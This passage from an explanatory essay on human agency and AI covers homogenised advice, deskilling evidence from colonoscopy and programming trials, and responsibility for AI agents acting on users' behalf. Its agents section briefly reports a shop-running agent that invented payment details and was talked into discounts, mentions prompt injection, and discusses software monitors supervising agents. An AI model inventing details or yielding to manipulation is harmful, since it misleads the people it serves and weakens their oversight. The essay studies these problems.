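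The two studies also found their strongest effects among similar people. Angela had several jobs, had lost a parent and had grown apart from her friends. Participants with such unstable lives reported the largest gains in agency, while a Singaporean teacher with many friends mostly used chatbots for paperwork. In Sharma's data, vulnerable users had higher rates of potential and actual disempowerment. Someone like Angela may get help from a chatbot that nobody else offers her and also be the least able to notice when its advice is bad. If the chatbot refused to discuss her problems, it would protect her from bad advice but deny her that help.

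Researchers could test such gains much as Bastani and colleagues tested learning, by comparing what people can do with the chatbot and later without it. People who still succeed without it have learned something. If they fail, their gains may still be real, just as someone who needs glasses can really read, but they depend on whoever supplies the chatbot to keep it available, affordable and honest.

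### Many people with the same adviser

Advice that is good for one person may have a different effect when millions receive it. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue that a whole society's behaviour and norms could become more alike when many people base important private decisions on AI advice with little checking or thought of their own. They call this reliance "AI delegation", though it is closer to what Shaw and Nave call surrender than to giving a chatbot a task while keeping control.

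Suppose 1,000 families each have to decide whether a father with dementia should move into a nursing home. On their own, 500 would choose the home. All of them ask chatbots whose advice slightly favours it, and one in five of the other 500 families changes its mind, which makes 600. Moving a parent into a home now seems more normal, so 600 of the next 1,000 families are inclined to choose it from the start. If chatbots again persuade one in five of the rest, the number rises to 680, and in the group after that to 744. Nobody has forced any family, and each may have received sensible advice.

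People's changed behaviour can then influence the chatbots, because families describe their decisions online and companies train new models on what they write. Researchers worry about "model collapse", in which models trained on the output of other models gradually lose information about how people write and live. Companies can reduce that problem by filtering out machine-written text. But filtering would not help here, because the families wrote honestly about real decisions that chatbots had already influenced.

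Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also worry about shared mistakes. If 1,000 people ask 1,000 independent friends, and each friend is wrong 10% of the time, about 100 people get bad advice, and the other 900 can warn them. If everyone instead asks one chatbot that gives them all the same answer and is also wrong 10% of the time, the average number of people who get bad advice is the same, but whenever the chatbot is wrong, all 1,000 are misled and nobody is left to notice. The Next Web describes an app called Moot in which five AI personas debate and vote on a user's life choices. If all five run on the same model, their agreement may be little more reliable than one opinion.

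Some evidence suggests that AI reduces variety in creative work. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which AI improved individual pieces of work but made different people's work more similar. In a 2024 study that *PAUSE* describes, novice designers who used the image generator Midjourney produced less varied designs than those who used an image search or no aid. But copying part of a picture is very different from adopting a chatbot's view of a parent's care, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno admit that nobody has shown that people widely delegate important decisions in this way. Most studies measure whether people use AI or are willing to, not whether they follow its advice.

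Uniform behaviour can sometimes be good. If every chatbot told people with chest pain to call an ambulance, more of them would survive. Behaviour may also stay varied, because people word their questions differently and personalised or competing chatbots may give different answers. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore predict that behaviour will become most uniform where a few companies supply most chatbots, their advice is similar, and users have little access to other expertise. Researchers could test this by comparing decisions in places with more and fewer human advisers. The people with the fewest alternatives, such as those who cannot afford a lawyer, also have the most to gain from a chatbot, so giving them affordable human advice would be a better way to protect variety than taking the chatbot away.

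## Skill and judgement at work when AI does part of the job, since 2023

Someone who uses a chatbot for advice about her father's care can choose to ask a nurse instead. At work, her employer often decides whether she uses AI, and other people rely on her skill. Patients need doctors who can find a growth in the bowel, and companies need programmers who notice when software is wrong. Rules on human oversight also assume that there are people with these skills.

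### What digital humanists write about work

The movement's textbook has two chapters on work. According to one, whether AI empowers or disempowers workers will depend on the design of the systems and on the law. The chapter starts from Bainbridge's ironies of automation and adds a change in how workers see themselves. In its main example, officials at a Swedish agency used software to assess applications for benefits. They remained formally responsible for each decision, but came to see themselves as go-betweens who kept the system running, and some were convinced that it could not be wrong. They could still overrule the software, but no longer believed that they had anything to add to it.

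The chapter also describes a Danish experiment in which people sorted waste for recycling with advice from an AI system. People who thought they were good at sorting used the advice to confirm their own view, and ignored it when it disagreed unless they were very unsure. Those with less confidence let the system guide them. Some users therefore made the decision themselves while others left it to the same software, which suggests that who decides depends only partly on the software's design.

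The other chapter takes an economist's view and distinguishes tasks, which belong to a job, from skills, which belong to a person. Managers often confuse the two. If software takes over routine tasks, the person can move on to others. A radiologist, for instance, might let AI analyse thousands of images and spend more time with patients. The chapter questions calls for mass retraining because nobody knows exactly which skills will become obsolete.

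The chapter also argues that the industrial revolution bundled work into jobs, partly because factories had to bring many people together at the same hours. AI can be useful in almost every industry, and digital networks let people coordinate without sharing a building or a shift. Society could then reconsider which work people want to keep for themselves, though the chapter leaves open whether this will happen. A more immediate problem is that the radiologist in the chapter's example can interpret the machine's output well only if he still knows how to read an image.

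Marleen Huysman, who studies organisations at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, thinks that researchers miss much of AI's effect on work when they look only at jobs or tasks. In *AI Reshaping Work Practices*, a lecture to the Vienna group, Huysman (2025) argued for studying a whole practice, meaning the connected activities that people regularly carry out with their tools. She finds second-order effects, which reach people other than the user, the most interesting.

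Her example is a broadcaster's department of about ten people who make advertisements for television shows. They adopted the image generator Midjourney to save money. One designer working alone now makes all the creative decisions at the start, and the production and post-production staff recreate the image that Midjourney made. Their work has become repetitive and needs little skill. A study of only the designer's task would have found faster work and more striking pictures, but would have missed the change in her colleagues' work.

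This case covers a single department, and Huysman says that long-term effects differ in every workplace, so we can't infer how common the pattern is. It does show that a worker can lose the chance to use a skill because of a tool that someone else operates. It is also unclear where the broadcaster will find its next concept designer if junior staff only copy finished images.

### Three kinds of skill change

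People use "deskilling" for three different changes. A doctor who stops searching an image closely because software does it may lose a skill she had. A trainee who has always had the software may never learn that skill. A pharmacist who buys ointments ready-made may no longer need to mix them by hand, in which case losing the skill does little harm.

Researchers need different evidence to show that people have lost a skill, never learned it or no longer need it. To detect a loss, they have to test the same people without the machine before and after they have used it. To find out whether newcomers fail to learn, they have to compare newcomers who have the machine with others who don't. Whether anyone still needs the skill depends on how well people and the machine perform together, including when the machine fails.

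### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, the examination of the large bowel with a camera. Doctors look for and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of quality is the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI tools mark suspected growths on the live video.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Across these 1,443 examinations, the share in which doctors found growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is about 60 fewer patients per 1,000,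 with a statistical margin of 16 to 105. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years' experience on average.

The patients and the workload differed between the two periods, however. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have carried out examinations more quickly, but the researchers had no record of how long each one took. The decline persisted when they adjusted for patients' sex and age, though they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. They also didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for an examination. The fall was steepest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to be followed by more ordinary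 ones regardless of what doctors do.

Another figure in the paper makes the cause harder to identify. With the AI on in the later period, doctors found growths in 25.3% of examinations, still below the 28.4% they had achieved before they had the tool. If they had only become worse at working alone, one would expect the tool to bring them back at least to their old level. Perhaps the later patients had fewer growths. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials comparing examinations with and without AI may overstate the AI's benefit, because doctors who are used to it do worse without it. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant after adjustment, so it does not show which explanation is right.

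Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. In a reply to letters about their paper, the Polish team called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for better trials. Yet *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling, so much public worry has rested on this one study.

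If AI did cause the decline, a lapse of attention is a more plausible explanation than lost knowledge, because doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less across the picture when AI was marking growths. A habit of waiting for the marks could form quickly and might also disappear quickly.

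### The Norwegian trial

A field trial from June 2026 gives some support to that idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, a different measure from the Polish one:

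| Doctors | Before AI | While using AI | After losing access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well at the end as at the beginning, so they had neither lost skill nor learned anything lasting from the tool.

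Pedersen and colleagues point out that researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work while those doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any harm might therefore fade after doctors stop using AI. This would be less reassuring for a doctor whose AI breaks down during a normal week than for one who moves to a hospital without it.

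The trial was also too small to rule out a real loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final detection rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%, and the lower figure would be a decline almost as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations each in the last phase. The trial also had no group of trainees who never used AI, so it can't show whether its trainees would have learned more from two years of ordinary practice. Earlier research suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 examinations, which makes a large hidden loss less likely.

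### Programmers who learned with AI

Evidence that people fail to acquire a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign newcomers to work with or without AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, did this with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. The participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. Half could ask a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

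Participants who had used the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. Shen and Tamkin report a 17% difference, though 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, but everyone in it finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without the chatbot had made more errors and had to fix them, which was probably how they learned. Programmers need the same skill to check code that a machine has written. A company that gives beginners such a tool may therefore end up with fewer people competent to supervise it.

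The researchers watched screen recordings and sorted the chatbot's users into six groups by how they had used it:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
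| Had the chatbot write everything and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the chatbot to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

A manager who saw only the finished program could not tell the people in the top row from those who pasted everything in. But the groups are very small, and participants chose their own way of working, so someone curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. The study randomised only whether participants had the chatbot.

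The trial covered about an hour of work with one unfamiliar library, Trio, and the quiz came straight afterwards. A programmer who uses Trio for months may learn it with or without AI. Participants also earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, which gave them little reason to learn, though deadlines at work can create similar pressure. However, the school experiment in Turkey found a similar loss when students could get answers from a chatbot.

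Surveys cover many more kinds of work but provide less evidence about skill. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, which Shen and Tamkin cite, knowledge workers (people who mainly handle information) reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. As with the brain recordings of people writing essays, less effort during a task doesn't show that anyone has lost a skill.

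### When a skill is worth giving up

Some doctors think the alarm about deskilling is misplaced. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal that published the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". If AI reliably spots growths, a doctor can spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. They compare this shift to the adoption of calculators and autopilots, and argue that it is harmless in itself and becomes unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the skills people need when the machine is absent or misleading.

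A rough calculation shows why the argument is attractive. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the Polish study, cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Suppose a hospital gains those 8 percentage points whenever the AI is on, and loses the Polish 6 points whenever it is off. If the AI is on for 95% of examinations, the average change is

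0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 6 = 7.3 percentage points.

Patients as a group would be much better off even though their doctors had become worse at working without the AI. The hospital could also postpone some examinations when the AI breaks down.

The 8-point gain is less certain than the calculation suggests. At Zhou's hospital at Stanford, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of examinations with AI and 41.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance, and her unit stopped using the tool. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from AI. A doctor in that position would be risking a skill for very little benefit, though a trainee might reasonably decide that the risk is worth taking.

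Breakdowns are also easier to deal with than other failures, because everybody notices them. In a letter published alongside that of van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov warn that doctors may start looking for the AI's marks instead of polyps, and would then miss whatever the AI misses. Nobody would know about those polyps, so the hospital's figures could look excellent for years. A skill that people no longer need for routine work may still be the only way to find out that the machine is wrong.

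A skill that one person can do without may still be valuable to others, such as citizens or a worker's team. The textbook gives the example of electronic vote counting. Almost any citizen can watch and understand a hand count of paper ballots, while checking a voting machine requires knowledge of software and data security. Officials may be glad to give up hand counting, but citizens lose a way to check an election for themselves. The textbook also cites experiments in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but more alike, so that they contributed less knowledge of their own. In the researchers' simulations, groups of such people did worse than groups without AI.

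### Remedies

The most common proposal is regular practice without the machine, as Bainbridge suggested for plant operators. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods with the AI switched off and to track doctors' performance with and without it separately. They report no test of this proposal. The Polish figures give some reason to doubt that such practice is enough, because doctors there performed nearly half of their later examinations, 648 of 1,382, without AI. If AI did cause the decline, working without it on alternate days didn't prevent it. Practice may help more when doctors learn afterwards what they missed, and separate records would at least show them if their unaided results were getting worse.

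People may also use AI when they have been told not to. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. The researchers had to change platforms and record participants' screens. An employer who bans AI on Fridays but keeps the same deadlines should expect similar results.

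Another remedy is to let workers form their own view before they see the machine's. The textbook cites an experiment in which people who received the system's advice only after studying the information themselves felt more capable and were more satisfied with their decisions. That is encouraging, but the experiments on chatbots showed that people can feel capable without being so. The method also suits some work better than other work. A radiologist can write down her opinion of an X-ray before she opens the AI's report, while a doctor moving a camera through the bowel sees the AI's marks as soon as they appear. The textbook also recommends "reflection machines", which raise objections to a person's proposed decision without recommending one themselves, and mentions promising early experiments in medicine.

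The best evidence is for a related idea, in which the person does the task and the AI comments on it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a trial in which 968 participants practised responding to others with empathy while AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost one standard deviation on most of the qualities measured, a large gain. According to the survey, such trials randomise the design of the tool and do not directly observe how people think, so the reason for the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself. Companies could try this with junior programmers by having them write the code and the AI review it, though they would have to accept slower work at first.

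Finally, the textbook recommends that employers involve workers in designing these systems, rather than hand them a finished product whose decisions they must sign. This recommendation is based more on an argument about control and responsibility than on any measurement of skill. Staff may well know best which steps in a job teach beginners the most. The broadcaster's production designers, for example, could have explained what they would stop learning once Midjourney supplied the image. But workers don't all want the same thing, and the colleague who now makes every creative decision may like the new arrangement. Staff may also prefer the tool that makes today's work easier. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people with the chatbot found the task easier but felt they had learned less. Before agreeing to a new system, staff representatives could ask for a trial period in which the company tests,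 at the start and end, what people can do without it.

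## AI agents that act on a person's behalf, since 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, including the travel site Expedia, and developers have since built agents that use browsers, email accounts and payment cards. A programmer who pastes in a chatbot's code without understanding it can still show it to a colleague before the company uses it, but an AI agent with access to the company's servers may install the code before a colleague sees it.

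Inria's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy paper from the French national institute for computer science, notes that AI agents acting on a person's behalf often run continuously and that the ideas behind them are not entirely new. Large language models have made these agents usable by people who cannot program.

### One instruction, many steps

Suppose Nora asks an agent to book her a cheap trip to Lisbon for her sister's wedding. The agent finds the invitation in her inbox, compares flights, buys a ticket, reserves a hotel room near the church and emails her sister the arrival time. It takes perhaps twenty steps to carry out her one instruction. When Nora opens the confirmation, she sees that her flight lands two hours after the ceremony begins and that the ticket is non-refundable.

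If a chatbot had only suggested the flight, Nora could have noticed the problem before paying. The agent also based its later steps on the mistake, so her sister now expects her at two, and Nora has to undo several arrangements with different companies, each with its own terms.

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an agent gets each of twenty steps right 99% of the time, and errors at one step don't affect the others, the chance that the whole trip is right is

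0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so almost one trip in five contains a mistake. Real steps do affect each other, since an agent that misreads the invitation may carry the error through the whole booking, or may notice it later and correct it. But reliability at each step can still give a misleading impression of reliability over a whole task.

### What people want to hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI before which tasks they would give to an agent. They recruited participants between April and July 2026, first through their own contacts and then through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life, and each participant judged one randomly chosen scenario from every area, for a total of 2,601 judgements. Participants rated how much of each task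 they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount").

| Area | Average | Chose "none" | Chose "the entire amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 10.4% | 21.1% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 31.8% | 10.0% |
| All nine areas | 2.06 | 16.0% | 15.0% |

Travel had the highest average of the nine areas, but in nearly four out of five answers about it, people kept at least part of the task for themselves. Personal finance was close to the overall average, but opinions were more divided, with about as many answers at one extreme as at the other. A bank that offered all its customers the same agent would not suit people at either extreme.

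Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting to automate a task. With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with about half a point more desire to automate. People who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors, although people worried about it a good deal when the task involved money or mental health. These are correlations, and people who want to be rid of a task may also persuade themselves to trust the software that does it.

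Wheeler and colleagues argue that a single scale from "none" to "all" is too coarse, because delegation has several parts:

- Execution is how much of the task the agent carries out.
- Collaboration is how far the person stays involved along the way.
- Leadership is how far the agent directs the work.
- Authority is whether important actions still need the person's approval, or whether she can review or reverse them.

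Nora could let the agent handle all the searching and paying but choose the flight herself, or let it plan the trip and then make every booking by hand. The survey gives some support for separating these parts, because people who thought a task needed more collaboration did not want less of it automated.

The evidence about authority is more limited because the researchers measured the other three parts with rating scales, while authority came up only in participants' own descriptions of how the AI should do the task. Participants asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result in 48.0% of the 2,156 usable descriptions, and to help or work alongside them in 66.2%; 25.6% included both requests. One participant wanted an agent to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". Participants explicitly kept a right to review, approve, choose or overrule in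 only 8.8% of the descriptions, or about 190.

That is a weak basis for the paper's conclusion that participants often wanted to keep oversight or final authority. The true share could be higher, though, because nobody asked participants directly whether they wanted to approve anything, and a person who asks for "help" may assume the decision is hers. The question also went only to people who wanted the AI to do at least part of the task. A better test would be to list an agent's steps and ask people to mark the ones that should wait for their approval.

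The participants were judging imaginary agents, and 61.9% of them had a positive attitude to AI. People might want to approve more of an agent's actions after losing money through its mistake, or fewer after using it for a year without trouble. The wish to stay involved seems stronger at work. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 study of 844 tasks in 104 occupations, in which workers most often preferred an equal partnership with AI. For nearly half the tasks, they wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary.

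### The cost of approval

An agent that handles Nora's email, shopping and calendar might take 200 actions a day. If she spends 20 seconds approving each one, she needs

200 × 20 = 4,000 seconds,

or about 67 minutes a day. If she reviews only ten, she needs a little over three minutes but never sees the other 190. In half of the survey's answers, people would have paid no more than five dollars a month to automate a task, so it is hard to imagine many of them giving up an hour a day to supervise it.

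Much depends on which ten actions she sees. Suppose four of the 200 would harm her. If the software picks ten at random, the chance that they include any of the four is about 19%. It makes more sense to sort actions by risk. In an April working paper, Hacker and Holweg (2026), a legal scholar and a business scholar, propose a "traffic light" system in which the authorisation a task needs depends on its risk. The level of automation would then vary between the steps of Nora's trip. The agent might search for flights freely, reserve a refundable room and tell her about it, and wait for her approval before buying a non-refundable ticket.

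Hacker and Holweg also want a statutory list of legal acts that nobody may delegate to an AI agent. The law already bars people from delegating some acts, even to another human. In Germany, for example, people must make their wills and get married in person.

Nora's agent went wrong when it read the invitation, a step that looks harmless, so a traffic light would not necessarily have saved her trip. When the agent later asked her to approve "Lisbon, Saturday, €140", everything on the screen would have been true. She could have caught the mistake only if the screen had shown the ceremony time next to the arrival time. Whoever designs the approval screen therefore has a kind of agenda control, even though Nora gives the final approval.

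Some harm is visible only when an agent's actions are added up. If Nora has to approve payments over €50, ten payments of €45 will go through without her approval, so she also needs a daily limit. Wheeler and colleagues mention an experiment in which Anthropic had an agent run a small shop for a month. The agent invented payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into unjustified discounts. A manager who approved each sale might have found every discount reasonable and still lost money.

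Alternatively, the user can approve a plan before the agent starts. Wheeler and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment with 248 people, in which the quality of an agent's plan and the user's involvement in carrying it out affected how well people judged whether to trust the agent and how well the two performed together. Approving a plan requires one decision instead of twenty, and Nora would probably have noticed a plan that said "choose the cheapest flight on Saturday". But an agent cannot plan for everything. If the morning flights sell out while it is working, it needs a new decision from her or a rule for such cases.

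Making actions reversible may be more useful. US rules already require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours when a customer books at least a week ahead. If every purchase by an agent came with such a period, Nora could review the day's bookings in the evening and cancel the bad ones. A cancellation period would not help with an email her sister has already read or a password the agent has given to a stranger, so such steps still need approval beforehand.

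### The responsibility gap

When an AI agent makes a mistake while acting for someone, somebody should have to answer for it. In a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines, nobody meets the conditions for being held responsible. We hold people responsible for an outcome if they knew, or could have known, what would happen and had enough control to prevent it. A manufacturer is responsible if a lawnmower is faulty, and its owner is responsible if they run it over someone's foot. But a machine that learns can change its own rules of behaviour while in use, so neither its manufacturer nor its user can predict what it will do. Matthias thought society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility no longer covered them.

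The argument has some force in Nora's case. She did not know about the flight until the agent had paid for it. The company that sells the agent never saw her invitation, and no engineer wrote a rule about weddings. Most agents today differ from the machines Matthias had in mind because their language model usually does not change while people use it. Today's agents are hard to predict mainly because they process so many different emails, websites and requests. Some websites contain hidden instructions meant to mislead agents, an attack called prompt injection.

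The company can still foresee mistakes of this kind, though not this particular one. If one trip in 200 has a serious error in its tests and it sells a million trips, it can expect serious errors in about 5,000 of them. It is responsible because it chose to sell the agent at that error rate, when it could have added a check that compares arrival times with events in the customer's calendar. The owner of a dog that sometimes bites is responsible in much the same way, without knowing whom it will bite next.

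A smaller gap remains if the company has tested carefully and its agent makes fewer mistakes than human travel agents do. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but Nora has still lost her money and missed her sister's wedding. The law can make the company pay without finding it at fault, as it does with many defective products. Nora may want more than a refund, but the law cannot find a guilty person if there is none.

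In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had been misinformed by its chatbot. The chatbot had wrongly told the man, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him, which the tribunal called a remarkable argument. The chatbot had only given information, but the same reasoning would apply even more clearly if it had charged his card.

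European law covers only part of Nora's problem. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules include software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the price of a useless ticket. Nora would have to rely on her contract with the company, whose terms the company wrote.

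### Meaningful human control

In a 2018 article, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, proposed a way to prevent such gaps. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people feared that a soldier who merely presses a button would count as in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

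Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. One can test this by changing the facts. Nora wants to attend the ceremony and would also like to save money. If the ceremony began at noon, an agent that tracks her reasons would book a morning flight. If it began at four, the agent would book the cheaper flight that lands at two. The agent in the example books the cheaper flight in both cases, so it tracks her wish to save money but not her reason for travelling. A company could test an agent on thousands of such pairs of cases before selling it.

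Tracing means following the outcome back to at least one person who designed or used the system and who understood both what it could do and that others could rightly hold her responsible for its effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control his car at the moment of the crash, but the crash can be traced to his decision to drink before driving. Nora may not meet the tracing condition. If the app never told her that it bought non-refundable tickets, she could not have understood the risk. A product manager who released the agent knowing that it often overlooked times in emails would meet the condition.

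An agent can satisfy one condition without satisfying the other. The product manager would be answerable for an agent even if it tracked Nora's reasons badly. Another agent might serve its users well for years, but if nobody at the company understood its limits, no suitable person could answer for its first serious mistake.

Neither condition requires Nora to approve 200 actions a day, which is the account's main practical advantage. She can have meaningful control over an agent she rarely looks at, as long as it responds to her reasons and someone understands it well enough to answer for it. But approving every step would give her little control if the screen hid the time of the ceremony.

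The account is less clear about whose reasons count. Nora wants a cheap flight that arrives on time, and the company may want a commission from a particular airline. An agent that reliably picked that airline would be responding to human reasons, but not hers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write of *relevant* reasons, so somebody has to decide which ones are relevant. The company that builds the agent is in the best position to do so unless a law or contract provides otherwise.

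An agent could also satisfy both conditions and still reduce what Nida-Rümelin calls human authorship. If it learned Nora's tastes so well that it booked every holiday as she would have, it would track her reasons perfectly, but she would no longer weigh them herself. This hardly matters for a flight to Lisbon, and people have long used human travel agents in the same way. It would matter more if the agent also chose which of her friends to write to.

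### Sharing responsibility

Buddeberg (2026), a philosopher at the University of Marburg, thinks that debates about AI focus too much on whom to blame or sue. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, she starts from an idea close to Nida-Rümelin's, that being responsible includes having to give reasons for what one does.

Buddeberg welcomes rules that put a person in charge of an AI system's decisions, but she sets demanding conditions for them to work. The person must be able to follow a proposed decision, know how the system works, understand and properly weigh the moral and legal issues, and have enough time to review the decision critically. Nora's 20 seconds per action would not be enough. Buddeberg adds that if nobody can understand why a system reached its result, the person in charge cannot justify it either, and can at best explain why people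 used the system. Nora could tell her sister that she had wanted to save an evening's work, but not why the agent had picked that flight.

Buddeberg's own proposal is wider. She draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel for the idea that people who can reason with one another share a responsibility to discover problems, discuss them and make sure that somebody takes on solving them. She also adopts the American political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea that people can contribute to an injustice without any of them doing anything a court would punish. When a court asks only who is liable, these people can plead ignorance, point to their employer or say that they could not have changed anything.

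Agents could easily cause problems of this kind. Suppose 10,000 people are looking for a room in a town with 12,000 rooms. Each person's agent reserves three refundable rooms, to be safe, and cancels two of them a day before arrival. The first 4,000 agents take every room. The other 6,000 travellers, and anyone who telephones, will find the town full for weeks, although there are enough rooms for everybody. No user has broken a rule, and each agent has done what its user wanted. On Buddeberg's view, the users, companies, hotels and regulators would have to recognise the problem together and agree on a remedy, such as a limit of one reservation per traveller.

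For Buddeberg, shared responsibility comes before individual responsibility and does not replace it, because people have to discuss a new problem before they can decide whose task it is. This is a reply to the usual objection that when everyone is responsible, nobody acts. She notes that shared responsibility falls on people to different degrees, depending on their power to act. She also follows Apel in wanting institutions for shared responsibility, and names the EU's AI Office as an example. In the hotel example, the companies have by far the most power, since a few engineers could change the behaviour of all the agents in an afternoon, so a public discussion that did not bind the companies would achieve little.

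### Chains of delegation

*Responsibility, Habit, and Control*, a January 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, explicitly treats the same difficulty as a problem for digital humanism. It deals with systems that are too fast or complex for people to intervene in real time, so people use other systems to supervise them. At an experimental road junction, for example, software in each car requests a central program's permission to cross. Financial regulators use AI to look for abuse by trading programs, many of which also use machine learning.

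Such chains make it hard to reconstruct what went wrong, and the people involved may each feel less accountable because so many others took part. The preprint insists that moral and legal responsibility stays with people and institutions, and divides it into layers. The right-hand column applies them to Nora's trip:

| Responsibility | Who has it | In Nora's case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers, developers and data scientists | Build in a check of arrival times against the calendar |
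| Operational | Operators and organisations that use the system | Watch for complaints about missed events and stop risky purchases |
| Institutional | Organisations and regulators | Settle who refunds the customer |
| Functional | The system, but only as an assigned role | Keep a log that shows where the invitation was misread |
| Behavioural | Those who design and deploy systems that shape habits | Find out whether one-tap approval has taught customers not to read |

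The last layer is the most original. A customer who taps "approve" forty times without a problem learns to approve out of habit. The company that designed the button helped form that habit, and blaming her for the forty-first tap would overlook the company's role.

Under the model, operators must monitor systems and step in where necessary, although the preprint opens with the observation that people often cannot do this in time. The duty makes sense only if operators can set limits in advance or slow the system down. The model also leaves little room for private users. Nora is neither an engineer nor an organisation, but she chose to use the agent and gave it a careless instruction, and her sister will reasonably expect an apology from her rather than from a data scientist.

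Supervision by software could reduce the time Nora spends approving actions. Suppose a second program checks all 200 of the day's actions, catches three of the four harmful ones and wrongly flags six harmless ones. Nora would then have nine to review, which takes three minutes, and one harmful action would get through. That is much better than reviewing a random sample of ten. But if both programs run on the same language model, they may misread the invitation in the same way. Somebody also has to answer for the second program, which makes the chain of responsibility longer.

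Agents may also deal with other people's agents. Wheeler and colleagues cite experiments in which consumers whose agents ran on weaker models got systematically worse deals. If a traveler's free agent negotiates with a hotel chain's expensive one, the traveler may overpay even though neither agent made a mistake that would show up in a log.

### Advice to the European Commission

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics advisory group published a joint statement on AI. The Commission called this an unusual step on its news page, according to *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by DG Humana, an institute for human dignity and technology.

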